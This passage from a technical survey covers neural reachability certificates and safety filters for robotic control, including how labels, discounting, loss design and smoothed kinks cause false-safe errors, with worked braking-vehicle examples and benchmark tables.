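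| System | State variables | False-safe rate, equation alone | False-safe rate, with labels | Effective safe volume, alone / with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D double integrator | 2 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41% / 41% |
| 3D double integrator | 6 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 97% / 97% |
| Dubins car | 3 | 0.06% | 0.04% | 92% / 93% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 5.75% | 1.07% | 88% / 91% |
| Underwater vehicle | 12 | 22.24% | 1.00% | 33% / 36% |
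| Vertical drone | 2 | 36.80% | 0.00% | 35% / 58% |
| Landing rocket | 7 | 76.45% | 1.17% | 9% / 24% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 88.14% | 0.16% | 6% / 32% |
| Quadruped trunk | 9 | 99.98% | 0.07% | 0% / 7% |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to which systems need labels. The equation alone works for a double integrator with six variables and fails for a drone with two. The five worst cases are the last four in the table and an inverted pendulum. In all five, gravity pulls the system toward failure unless the controller acts.

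For the cart-pole, the comparison is between the equation alone and labels alone, because the labelled networks gave the equation zero weight. The same was true for the quadruped trunk, the underwater vehicle and a robot arm. The claimed set of the equation-only cart-pole networks had a 65% overlap with the grid solution, so at most 35% of the accepted states were truly unsafe, even though 88% of the rollouts from accepted states failed. Most of the failed rollouts therefore began in states that a better policy could have saved. Using the same settings for both methods isolates the effect of the labels, but it leaves open how well the equation alone would do with its own tuning.

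On the inverted pendulum, Derajić and colleagues also varied the share of the loss that came from the equation, using three seeds per value. Results varied little for shares from 0 to 0.5, with false-safe rates below 0.3% and effective safe volumes between 20.2% and 22.1%. At 0.7, every network's claimed safe set was empty. At 0.9 and 1, networks accepted some states, but all of those states failed their rollouts. The limit of 0.5 is specific to the pendulum, since a share of 0.9 worked for the 1D double integrator.

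### What an expert's avoidance shows

Sometimes nobody can write down the constraint function. Tailgating, for example, is hard to define, but a good driver can demonstrate how to avoid it. *Inverse constraint learning* infers the forbidden states from such demonstrations by looking for states that would help with the task but that the expert never enters.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that the ideal version of this method recovers the states where failure is inevitable, and not just the failure set. An expert who never fails can't enter the tube either. The method trains a classifier to separate the expert's states from those of a policy that ignores the constraint and visits every state with some probability. The best classifier output is

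$$\log\frac{\rho_{\text{free}}(x)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(x)},$$

where each $\rho$ is the frequency with which a policy visits state $x$. The output is infinite where the expert never goes. If the expert visits every safe state with some probability, those places are exactly the tube.

That last assumption rarely holds. A driver who never brakes harder than 1 m/s² will never be 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s, although full braking would stop the vehicle in 4 m. The driver avoids that state out of habit, so labeling it "unsafe" would be a false-unsafe error. Qadri and colleagues used about 200 demonstrations per robot and attribute their classification errors to such gaps in the demonstrations.

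An expert's visit to a state is stronger evidence that the state is safe than the lack of a visit is that it is unsafe. If the expert later stops safely, the state was safe for the expert's vehicle, but it may not be safe for another. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop from 4 m/s when it is 2.5 m from an obstacle. The vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 4 m, so copying the label to it creates a false-safe state. Qadri and colleagues found that the inferred set changes with the robot's agility. They argue that a constraint learned from a very agile robot will not make a less agile one overcautious. This holds for a policy optimized over whole trajectories, which can still account for the later collision, but a safety filter that uses the same constraint as its certificate cannot.

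In practice the classifier's output is finite, so someone must choose a threshold. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a network toward −1 on the expert's states and +1 on states visited by a simulated policy, and label a state safe if the output is below $\delta$. Where the expert has made $n_E$ visits and the simulated policy $n_S$, the squared loss is smallest at

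$$\frac{n_S-n_E}{n_S+n_E}.$$

The threshold of 0.6 used on two of the four systems therefore accepts a region as long as it has fewer than four simulated visits for each expert visit. A higher threshold accepts more states. The loss doesn't constrain the network's output in states that neither policy visits, so the label there depends on how the network extrapolates.

Yang and Sibai report that performance is highly sensitive to this threshold. They also trained barriers on true labels for comparison. For the inverted pendulum, collision rates were below 1% with either kind of label. A planar quadrotor crashed in 17.1% of runs with inferred labels and 1.5% with true ones. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that trained the barrier only at the end. Retraining it in every iteration reduced the 17.1% rate to 9.3%.

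### How discounting moves the boundary

Reinforcement learning can estimate the value function from simulated steps, even without a formula for the dynamics. The natural update replaces $V(x)$ with $\min\{c(x),\max_u V(x')\}$, where $x'$ is the next state. However, any constant below $c$ also survives this update unchanged, so it has the same defect as the stationary equation. Ganai and colleagues describe a common remedy, which in the sign convention used here is

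$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,c(x)+\gamma\min\{c(x),\ \max_u V(x')\},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

With discounting, the equation has a single solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes a related form of discounting from earlier work, in which the effect of incorrect initial values also fades over time.

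The new solution still differs from the true value function, because each step mixes in some of the present margin. The result is too high wherever the margin is going to shrink. For the vehicle at 3.5 m and 4 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, the discounted value is a weighted average of the distances during braking, in which the final −0.5 m has weight $\gamma^{20}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ the value is −0.23 m, which still correctly labels the state unsafe. With $\gamma=0.95$ it is +0.65 m, which labels the state safe. The boundary at 4 m/s should be 4 m from the wall, but it moves to 3.73 m with $\gamma=0.99$ and to 2.85 m with $\gamma=0.95$.

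As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the boundary converges to the true one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) proves this, then assumes that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 for the difference not to matter. In the braking example, $\gamma = 0.99$ is not close enough, because it leaves a false-safe strip 27 cm wide. The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on the step length, since a factor of 0.99 with steps of 0.01 s discounts the future about as fast as 0.90 with steps of 0.1 s.

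Discounted rewards can also label unsafe states safe. Tan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for every step before failure, so a state that can survive at most $k$ steps has the value $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, while a safe state has the value $1/(1-\gamma)$. They classified a state as safe if its value was above a threshold $R$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and their threshold of 50, an unsafe state counts as safe if it is at least 69 steps from failure. The vehicle at 3.5 m hits the wall after about 1.3 seconds. With steps of 0.1 s, its value is about 12 and it is correctly classified as unsafe, but with steps of 0.01 s, its value is about 73 and it is wrongly classified as safe.

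Raising the threshold extends the look-ahead but reduces the network error the method can tolerate. If failure can take up to $H$ steps to occur from a doomed state, Tan and colleagues' method tolerates errors below $\gamma^H/(2(1-\gamma))$. On a scale from 0 to 100, with $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is about 45 when $H$ is 10 and 0.33 when $H$ is 500.

More recent work, *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tries to keep training stable without making the values less accurate. Each training target is the worst margin over a random number of simulated steps. The target also includes the network's own estimate of what follows, with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. Omitting the estimate keeps training stable, but the target then covers only the simulated steps and may be too high. This bias vanishes only as the average number of steps increases. Chen and colleagues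 report more accurate boundaries and margins than one-step training gives, on simulated and real humanoid robots. They acknowledge that their reference labels may be biased, because they assume that a robot that ends an episode safely will stay safe.

A different reward makes truncation err toward labeling safe states unsafe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward only when the system first reaches a base set without having failed. For the braking vehicle, this set could be all standstill states in front of the wall. Arrival after $k$ steps earns a reward of $\beta^k$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. This is positive however late the vehicle arrives, so discounting does not change which states count as feasible. A learned version still needs a threshold above zero to allow for network error, but that threshold rejects states from which the vehicle arrives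 late, rather than accepting states from which it fails late.

### Weak controllers and weak disturbances

Many labels come from a suboptimal policy. Ganai and colleagues explain that each policy avoids failure from its own set of states, and that the largest feasible set is the union of these sets. A poor controller can therefore cause safe states to be labelled unsafe but not the reverse, provided that the simulation runs long enough and applies the worst modelled disturbance. A poor disturbance policy, such as the random gusts in the earlier rollout example, causes some unsafe states to be labelled safe. Methods that learn both policies together can make either error.

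Derajić and colleagues measured the effect of a weak controller by replacing the tree search with a search that samples random control sequences and refines the best. On the pendulum, the sampling search kept the system within the limits from only a few of the truly safe starting states, while the tree search succeeded from all of them. Networks trained on labels from the sampling search had an effective safe volume of 8%, compared with 22% for tree-search labels. For the vertical drone and the cart-pole, the networks trained on sampling-search labels accepted no states.

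A certificate trained on cautious labels can still accept unsafe states. With sampled labels, the landing-rocket networks accepted only about 5% of the box, but 56% of the rollouts from those states failed. Yang and Sibai saw a related problem with an earlier method that labels a state unsafe if the expert would rarely take the action leading to it. On the pendulum, where demonstrations were dense, these states lay beside the expert's own, so nearly identical states received opposite labels. On the quadrotor, the method led to collisions in 66% of runs.

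### Checking labels before training

The most useful check on a "safe" label is to look at where its trajectory ends. If the vehicle has stopped in front of the wall, it can stay there, and the label is correct in the model. If it is still approaching the wall when the simulation ends, the state should count as undecided until a longer simulation shows whether it stops in time. For example, a vehicle that starts braking 3.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s is still moving at 2 m/s after one second, and it hits the wall within the next second.

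Many systems have no such resting state. For these, an engineer can relabel a sample of states whose labels are near zero, using twice the look-ahead and the same step length. If labels change from safe to unsafe, the original look-ahead was too short. The engineer can also test the search by retaining more trajectories. Labels that then change from unsafe to safe show that the search was missing manoeuvres. An engineer who halves the step length has to double the number of steps to keep the look-ahead the same.

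When the training targets are discounted values, undiscounted rollouts from the same sample show how far the boundary has moved. Retraining with a larger $\gamma$ or a different threshold shows whether discounting is responsible. When the targets come from demonstrations, it helps to count the expert's visits near each label and leave unvisited regions unlabelled. The expert's vehicle must also have the same braking and steering limits as the vehicle that will use the certificate, including when it carries a load.

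Training on the equation alone uses no labels that could be inspected, but checking a few states known to be safe or unsafe can reveal a constant solution. The braking vehicle is safe at rest 5 m from the wall and unsafe at 5 m/s 1 m from the wall, and no constant gives both states the correct sign.

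## Approximation error at the edge of the safe set

A network trained on perfect targets still reproduces them only approximately. Most of that error doesn't change whether a state is classified as safe, because the classification depends only on the sign of the output. Suppose a network overstates the braking vehicle's value by 0.2 m everywhere. At 4 m/s and 10 m from the wall, it returns 6.2 m instead of 6 m and correctly classifies the state as safe. At the same speed and 1 m from the wall, it returns −2.8 m instead of −3 m and correctly classifies the state as unsafe. The error matters only between 3.8 m and 4 m, where the true value is negative but the output is positive. A vehicle that starts braking 3.9 m from the wall hits it at $\sqrt{16-4\times 3.9}\approx 0.63$ m/s.

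### How wide the false-safe strip is

If the network overstates $V$ by $e$ near the boundary, the false-safe states are those with $-e\le V<0$. They form a strip whose width is roughly the error divided by the slope:

$$\text{width}\approx\frac{e}{|\nabla V|}.$$

The strip is therefore widest where the value function is flattest. For the braking vehicle, the slope with respect to distance is 1, so an error of 0.2 m gives a strip 0.2 m wide. The slope with respect to speed is $-v/2$, so the same error gives a wider strip in speed when the vehicle is moving slowly. At 4 m from the wall, the certificate accepts speeds up to 4.1 m/s instead of 4 m/s. At 6 cm, it accepts speeds up to about 1 m/s instead of about 0.5 m/s.

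A vehicle that brakes fully from inside the strip hits the wall at a speed of $2\sqrt{-V}$. An error of 0.2 m allows impacts at up to 0.89 m/s, whatever the vehicle's initial speed. Halving the maximum impact speed requires cutting the error to a quarter.

In the box with distances up to 10 m and speeds up to 5 m/s, this strip contains only 1.8% of the states. A loss averaged over the box depends mostly on the other 98%, where an error of this size is harmless.

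### A symmetric loss has no safe direction

Training a network on squared error penalizes errors of +0.2 m and −0.2 m equally, even though the first creates a false-safe strip and the second a false-unsafe strip.

Training on the equation has the same problem. The functions $V+0.1\,\tau$ and $V-0.1\,\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time remaining, have the same slopes in distance and speed as $V$, so the Hamiltonian $H$ is unchanged. The equation residual $r=H-\partial_\tau\hat V$ is −0.1 for the first function and +0.1 for the second, so a loss on its absolute value is the same for both. With two seconds remaining, the first function classifies a vehicle moving at 4 m/s as safe from 3.8 m outward, and the second only from 4.2 m.

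The sign of the error is then largely random, apart from any systematic bias from kinks. In tests by Givens and colleagues, DeepReach's output was at or below the true value at 66% of states on Air3D and 47% on Air6D.

### Weighting states near the boundary

The mildest repair weights errors near the boundary more heavily. Derajić multiplied each squared error by $1+1000\,e^{-10V^2}$, where $V$ is the target value. This weight is 1,001 at the boundary ($V=0$), 671 at $V=\pm0.2$, and close to 1 at $V=\pm1$. Derajić tested this on a robot that drives at a constant 0.5 m/s and can only steer.

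With these weights, the false-safe share of all states fell from 2.0% to 1.6%, false-unsafe errors also fell, and the overlap with the computed safe set rose from 0.92 to 0.94. The weights make the boundary more accurate without favouring either side, and Derajić describes the loss as neither one-sided nor conservative. The validation set may contain rotated or mirrored copies of training maps, so these figures don't measure performance in new scenes. Closed-loop tests in an unseen house are better evidence of that, and the weighted version did at least as well in them as the unweighted one.

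A second loss adds a term that rewards agreement in sign between the output and the target. *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (2025) shows that the best output for a single target keeps the target's sign. Derajić gives a formula for this output. If the squared error has weight $\lambda$ and the target $y$ is close to zero, the formula reduces to

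$$\hat y\approx y\left(1+\frac{1-\lambda}{2\lambda}\right).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the value used in training, the best output near the boundary is 5.5 times the target. By the width formula, making the function 5.5 times steeper makes the strip 5.5 times narrower for the same output error. The overlap score rose from 0.967 to 0.975. However, outputs near the boundary no longer measure the margin in metres. The loss also treats targets of +0.1 and −0.1 symmetrically, so it still doesn't favour errors on the safe side.

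### Penalizing false-safe errors more heavily

A loss can also penalize false-safe errors more heavily than false-unsafe ones. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) does this with a separate penalty for each kind of misclassification.

The effect of penalizing overestimates more heavily depends on when the extra penalty applies. Suppose the network can't distinguish two equally common groups of states, with true values of +0.2 m and −0.2 m. An output of 0 minimizes the squared error. If every overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate, the best output is −0.16 m, and the certificate rejects both groups. But if the extra penalty applies only while the output is positive and the label negative, it disappears once the output reaches 0, so the best output stays at 0, with no margin.

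The penalty in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* is of this second kind. On a 40-variable problem with a known solution, the trained network still had an error rate of 2.3% for wrongly accepting states as safe, compared with 0.03% for wrongly rejecting them.

MADR, a DeepReach variant that also learns from simulated manoeuvres, has a similar penalty for accepting states whose rollouts failed. In tests by Givens and colleagues, it still accepted 2.66% of the unsafe states on Air3D, compared with 0.22% for DeepReach. The penalty is therefore not enough to prevent these errors, but the comparison doesn't show that it does harm, because MADR's training differs in other ways too.

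Any such penalty also acts only at sampled states. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) penalized samples in the failure set that the certificate accepted. They also penalized samples at the edge of the claimed safe set where no input could satisfy the barrier condition. Their guarantee requires both penalties to be zero as the spacing between samples shrinks toward zero. In their spacecraft test, the samples were one unit apart in each of six variables, and the spacecraft had to stay at least 0.25 units from its target. By volume, only about four of the 4,096 samples would fall within that distance, so a loss of zero is weak evidence even that the certificate rejects the failure set.

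### Capping the certificate at the present margin

No training is needed to exclude the failure set, because the constraint function $c$ already identifies it. An early step in this direction came from Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*. Their method, ExactBC, writes the certificate as

$$\hat V(x,\tau)=c(x)+\tau\,N(x,\tau),$$

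where $N$ is the network's output. When no time remains, $\hat V$ equals $c$ whatever the network returns, so the terminal condition needs no loss term. For a bicycle-like robot among obstacles, the safe volume left after a statistical correction rose from 41% with DeepReach to 61%. A version without the factor $\tau$, which also learned only the difference from $c$, reached 35%. This suggests that the gain came from meeting the terminal condition exactly.

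However, $N$ can be positive, and then $\hat V$ exceeds $c$. The DeepReach baseline of Givens and colleagues uses this construction, and on Air3D its output exceeded $c$ by up to 0.018. Since $c$ is only slightly negative just inside the failure set, an overshoot there can make the certificate classify a failed state as safe.

Subtracting a term that can't be negative removes this error. Givens and colleagues use

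$$\hat V(x,\tau)=c(x)-\tau\,\mathrm{softplus}\big(N(x,\tau)\big),\qquad \mathrm{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)>0.$$

Now $\hat V\ge 0$ implies $c\ge 0$, so the certificate rejects every state in the failure set, even before training. Derajić and colleagues use the same idea without the time variable.

The construction also makes learning easier, because the network no longer has to reproduce the shapes of the obstacles. In Derajić's tests with moving obstacles, networks with this structure needed about 10 passes through the data to reach the overlap score that direct regression reached after 50. The smallest (2,790 parameters) ended with a higher score than the largest direct-regression network (6,670 parameters). In simulation, a planner completed 3 to 8 percentage points more runs with the capped certificate than with direct regression.

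The cap does not prevent false-safe states in the rest of the backward reachable tube. A network that subtracts only 95% of the braking distance satisfies $\hat V\le c$ everywhere but classifies the vehicle as safe at 3.8 m and 4 m/s. The equation loss that Derajić and colleagues combine with their capped network squares its error, so it does not specifically guard against this mistake.

### Why a subsolution claims no unsafe state

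Excluding the rest of the tube requires a condition on how the certificate changes along trajectories. A *subsolution* satisfies two inequalities:

$$\hat V\le c,\qquad r=H(x,\nabla\hat V)-\partial_\tau\hat V\ge 0.$$

The proof that it accepts no unsafe state is short if $\hat V$ is smooth. Start from a state where $\hat V(x,\tau)=a\ge 0$. Because $r\ge 0$, the controller can choose an input at each moment $s$ such that, whatever the modelled disturbance does,

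$$\frac{d}{ds}\hat V\big(x(s),\tau-s\big)=\nabla\hat V\cdot f-\partial_\tau\hat V\ \ge\ 0.$$

The output therefore never falls below $a$, and since it never exceeds $c$,

$$c(x(s))\ \ge\ \hat V\big(x(s),\tau-s\big)\ \ge\ a\ \ge\ 0$$

for the whole horizon. The trajectory never enters the failure set, so the starting state is safe. If $a$ is positive, $r\ge 0$ need hold only where the certificate claims safety, because the trajectory never leaves that region. For functions with kinks, Givens and colleagues rely on a comparison principle that gives the same result.

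Both inequalities are necessary. The function $V+0.2$ has $r=0$ for an approaching vehicle but exceeds $c$ when the vehicle is at rest. The function that uses 95% of the braking distance stays below $c$, but full braking at 4 m/s gives $r=-4+3.8=-0.2$. The earlier cautious function, $d-v^2/2$, satisfies both inequalities, with $r=v$ for an approaching vehicle.

A subsolution can still be useless. If the vehicle's speed is at most 5 m/s, the function $d-5\tau$ satisfies both inequalities, because the distance can't shrink faster than that. With two seconds remaining, it rejects every state within 10 m of the wall, even if the vehicle is at rest. A training method therefore has to look for a large subsolution.

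### How ConDR trains toward a subsolution

ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, builds the first inequality into the network and trains toward the second. Since training never meets its target exactly, they aim for $r\ge\varepsilon$, with a small positive margin $\varepsilon$. The residual can then miss its target by up to $\varepsilon$ and still be non-negative. With the sign convention used here, the loss is

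$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\varepsilon-r)\big]+1.2\,\mathbb E\big[\min(|r-\varepsilon|,\,c-\hat V)\big]+0.15\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,r-\varepsilon)\big].$$

The first term penalizes residuals below the margin. On its own, it would allow the network to reject every state. The second term is small only if, at each state, either the residual is close to $\varepsilon$ or the output is close to $c$. This matches the original equation, in which at least one of the two inequalities must be an equality. The third term, which has a much smaller weight, pulls overly large residuals toward $\varepsilon$.

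Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution $V_\varepsilon$ of the shifted equation satisfies

$$V-\varepsilon\tau\ \le\ V_\varepsilon\ \le\ V.$$

The upper bound holds because $V_\varepsilon$ is a subsolution. For the lower bound, $V-\varepsilon\tau$ never exceeds $c$ and has a residual of at least $\varepsilon$, so it can't lie above the exact solution of the shifted equation. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ m/s and two seconds remaining, the exact solution for the braking vehicle would lose at most 20 cm of safe distance and classify no unsafe state as safe. The margin also allows for some error in the vehicle model.

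This theorem applies to the exact solution, not to the trained network. The network satisfies $\hat V\le c$ by construction, but the only support for $r\ge 0$ is training at sampled points. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) warns that a network's loss in some regions may be much higher than any observed during training. Sampling the residual after training can give a statistical bound, but not a proof for every state.

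### What ConDR achieved in tests

Givens and colleagues tested ConDR on four systems over a one-second horizon. Air3D and Air6D are the pursuit problems with three and six variables. The other two are a system of three cooperating vehicles with nine variables and a quadrotor with 13 variables that must avoid a cylinder. The team trained five networks per method on Air3D and three per method on each of the other systems. The margin was 0.085 for the quadrotor and 0.02 for the other systems. They also trained ConDR-MADR, which adds MADR's simulated manoeuvres to the ConDR loss.

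Only the pursuit problems have a grid solution for checking the claimed sets:

| Measure | DeepReach | ConDR | MADR | ConDR-MADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states accepted, Air3D | 0.22% | 0.09% | 2.66% | 1.72% |
| Unsafe states accepted, Air6D | 1.23% | 0.06% | 1.96% | 0.23% |
| Safe states rejected, Air3D | 0.59% | 0.71% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| Safe states rejected, Air6D | 0.32% | 0.65% | 0.40% | 0.52% |
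| States with $\hat V\le V$, Air3D | 66% | 96% | 44% | 74% |
| States with $\hat V\le V$, Air6D | 47% | 99% | 53% | 93% |

On Air6D, ConDR accepts about one-twentieth as many unsafe states as DeepReach but rejects twice as many safe ones. The gain on Air3D is less certain because all the false-safe errors came from one of the five networks. ConDR-MADR accepts more unsafe states than ConDR on both systems. Givens and colleagues attribute this to the loss on the simulated manoeuvres, which pulls the network away from the one-sided target.

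They then used each certificate in a switching filter, with evasive inputs computed from the learned gradient. In the pursuit problems, the nominal command was to fly straight. They tested each network from 400 starting states, and the table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Test | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR | MADR | ConDR-MADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts, direct pursuit | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
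| Air3D, safe starts, learned adversary | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% | 15.3% |
| Air6D, safe starts, direct pursuit | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Air6D, safe starts, learned adversary | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Air3D, unverified starts | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 21.9% | 20.1% |
| Air6D, unverified starts | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Three vehicles, unverified starts | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
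| Quadrotor, unverified starts | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

"Safe starts" are starting states that the grid solution confirms as safe. The unverified starts were only known to be some distance from the failure set, so some of the collisions from them may have been unavoidable. ConDR had the lowest collision rate in every test. It intervened about as often as DeepReach, except on the quadrotor, where ConDR intervened in 1.4% of time steps and DeepReach in 0.6%.

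The zero in the first row comes from 2,000 runs, so by the $3/n$ rule, the average collision rate of these five networks in that test is below about 0.15%.

In the fourth row, ConDR accepts very few unsafe states on Air6D, and its output is at or below the true value almost everywhere. The aircraft should therefore usually still be able to escape when the filter takes over, yet 7.8% of the runs ended in a collision. Wrong evasive inputs and delays between control updates are both likely causes, but the tests don't separate their effects.

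### How rejecting every state doubled the collisions

Givens and colleagues also added the parts of ConDR to DeepReach one at a time, again using Air3D with safe starts and direct pursuit.

| Version | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.6% |
| With the cap $\hat V\le c$ | 0.14% | 0.35% | 1.9% |
| Cap and first loss term only, $\varepsilon=0$ | 0% | 100% | 34.8% |
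| Second loss term added | 0.02% | 0.83% | 2.2% |
| Third loss term added | 0.21% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| Margin $\varepsilon=0.02$ added (ConDR) | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.0% |
| ConDR without the cap | 1.07% | 0.68% | 9.0% |

The networks in the third row rejected every state, so they had no false-safe errors. But 34.8% of the runs ended in a collision, almost twice the 17.8% without a filter.

For the braking vehicle, the function $d-5\tau$ from the earlier example rejects every state within 10 m of the wall, so the filter overrides every command there. The filter chooses the evasive input based on how the function's output changes with speed, but this function doesn't depend on speed. Full braking and full acceleration therefore score equally, and rounding errors may determine which one the filter applies.

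The aircraft have the same problem. Turning doesn't immediately change the distance between them, so a function equal to that distance minus a large constant can't be used to choose which way to turn. The networks may have learned something more complicated, but the first loss term didn't require them to learn a useful direction. Flying straight avoided a collision in 82% of the runs, but the filter replaced it at every step with turns that had no such justification.

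If the filter's evasive input is good, a false-unsafe state only reduces performance. Elsewhere in the table, the rate of false-safe states is also a poor predictor of collisions. Adding the third loss term raised the share of unsafe states accepted from 0.02% to 0.21%, while collisions fell from 2.2% to 1.3%.

Adding the cap to DeepReach cut collisions by more than half, and removing it from ConDR made ConDR perform worse than unmodified DeepReach. The cap also raised the share of states with $\hat V\le V$ from 66% to 91%. Where the aircraft are already as close as they will get under the best control, $V$ equals $c$, so the cap prevents overestimates there regardless of training.

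### Whether a level shift would do the same

ConDR is arguably more than DeepReach with a higher threshold, because raising the threshold applies the same correction to every state. Raising it after training is a common repair. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), for example, treats the learned safe set as a candidate and keeps only states whose output exceeds an estimated error bound. The shift has to be large enough for the worst errors it must correct. If a network overstates the braking vehicle's value by 0.2 m only near 4 m/s, raising the threshold by 0.2 m also removes 0.2 m of usable distance at every other speed.

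Givens and colleagues tested the objection that ConDR is only a shifted DeepReach. They adjusted each network's threshold until it accepted at most a given share of the unsafe states, then measured how much of the box it rejected. If the objection were right, ConDR and DeepReach would reject equal volumes.

| Unsafe states accepted | Air3D, DeepReach | Air3D, ConDR | Air6D, DeepReach | Air6D, ConDR |
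|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 8.54% | 8.27% | 7.16% | 7.16% |
| At most 3% | 8.76% | 8.50% | 7.34% | 7.36% |
| At most 1% | 9.00% | 8.82% | 7.60% | 7.63% |

On Air3D, ConDR's advantage is more than a shift. The true tube fills 8.63% of the box, so a certificate that accepts 1% of the tube must reject at least 8.54% of the box. DeepReach exceeds that minimum by 0.46 percentage points and ConDR by 0.28, about 40% less. On Air6D the two are practically tied, with DeepReach very slightly ahead at the two stricter levels, so by this measure ConDR's advantage there could be little more than a shift.

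The levels in this comparison are also loose. On Air3D, both methods accept fewer than 1% of the unsafe states without any adjustment, so matching them at 1% meant lowering their thresholds. An engineer would be more interested in raising the thresholds to accept fewer unsafe states.

In the closed-loop version of the test, Givens and colleagues raised the thresholds step by step and repeated the runs from safe starts. On Air3D, the baselines needed a threshold of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions, and they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than unshifted ConDR. On Air6D, ConDR had the fewest collisions at every threshold, with no more interventions than the others. The two filters are therefore not equivalent, despite the near-tie in volume. A higher threshold makes the filter act earlier, but it doesn't change the learned gradient, so it can't correct a wrong evasive input.

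## Sharp kinks in the value function

The braking vehicle's value function is smooth because full braking is always the best response to the wall. A choice between evasions creates kinks. Suppose the brakes have failed and a post stands ahead, but the vehicle can still shift sideways at up to 1 m/s. It clears the post if it passes at least 1 m to either side of the post's centre. If the vehicle is $y$ metres off the centre line and reaches the post in $t$ seconds, shifting right leaves a clearance of $y+t-1$ and shifting left leaves $-y+t-1$. The value is the larger of the two:

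$$V=|y|+t-1.$$

With 0.95 s left, the value function is $|y|-0.05$, so the vehicle can't avoid the post if it is within 5 cm of the centre line. The slope jumps from −1 to +1 at $y=0$, where the better direction changes, so the graph forms a V-shaped valley.

Obstacles on several sides create ridges instead. A vehicle between two walls 2 m apart, at offset $y$ meters from the midline, has margins of $1+y$ and $1-y$. The value is the smaller margin, $V=1-|y|$, which peaks at the midline.

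The true value function for several obstacles can be lower than the minimum of the value functions computed for each obstacle separately. For example, one post may be avoidable only by swerving left and another only by swerving right, so a state can be safe for each post alone but unsafe when both are present. Jang and Xiao tested such a minimum with accurate single-obstacle values. In scenes with dead ends, 1.3% of the rollouts from states that the minimum classified as safe ended in a collision.

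### Smoothing raises valleys and lowers ridges

A smooth network can't reproduce a kink exactly, so it rounds it off. One way to imitate this is to replace $|y|$ with $\sqrt{y^2+0.1^2}$. With 0.95 s left, the value becomes

$$\hat V(y)=\sqrt{y^2+0.1^2}-0.05,$$

which is never below +0.05. The unsafe strip has vanished, and the certificate accepts a vehicle that is heading straight for the post. Across a lane 10 m wide, the average error is only about 5 mm. Less rounding leaves part of the strip in place. With 0.04 instead of 0.1, the strip is 6 cm wide instead of 10 cm.

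The same rounding is harmless on a ridge. Between the two walls, it lowers the value by 10 cm in the middle, where there is plenty of room. It also moves the safe boundary inward by 5 mm at each wall, so all the errors are false-unsafe.

Grid solutions have the same weakness at valleys. If neighbouring grid points lie 5 cm to either side of the centre line, the value at both is zero. Linear interpolation then gives zero everywhere between them, so the whole unsafe strip counts as safe.

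Designers can choose whether smoothing a kink makes the value too low or too high. Jang and Xiao combine the distances to several obstacles with a *soft minimum*, a smooth formula whose result never exceeds the true minimum. With their smoothing setting and six obstacles, the result is too low by at most $0.02\ln 6\approx0.036$. A soft maximum errs upward, so using one for a choice between evasions would be unsafe.

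Rounding also removes the slope that a filter needs. At $y=0$ the rounded function is flat, so steering appears to have no effect. Suppose 1.5 s remain, which is enough time to pass the post on either side. The rounded value is 0.6, and with $\gamma=1$ per second the barrier condition is

$$0\cdot u-1\ \ge\ -0.6,$$

where $u$ is the sideways speed and the −1 comes from the time running out. No input satisfies this. If the quadratic program has a slack variable, the slack it needs is the same for every input, so it returns the nominal command. A vehicle told to drive straight ahead continues toward the post.

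Lowering the whole function by 0.1 would remove the false-safe states, because $\sqrt{y^2+0.1^2}-0.1$ never exceeds $|y|$, but it wouldn't restore the slope. With 0.95 s left, the edge of the claimed safe set would be 11 cm from the centre line, where the rounded slope is only 0.75. The calculated benefit of steering would then be a quarter less than needed to keep the value from falling.

### A tiny residual with a large error

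Making the kinks sharper doesn't always make the function more accurate. Consider

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial\tau}=\left|\frac{\partial W}{\partial x}\right|,\qquad W(x,0)=0.$$

This equation describes a point that can move along a line at up to 1 m/s and whose margin depends only on where it ends. Every end position has a margin of zero, so the true value is 0 everywhere. But the tent-shaped function

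$$W(x,\tau)=\max(0,\ \tau-|x|)$$

also satisfies the equation almost everywhere. Inside the tent both sides equal 1, and outside it both equal 0. The equation fails only on the ridge at $x=0$ and along the edges at $|x|=\tau$. These lines have no area, so randomly sampled points almost never land on them. With one second left, the tent is 1 m too high at its peak.

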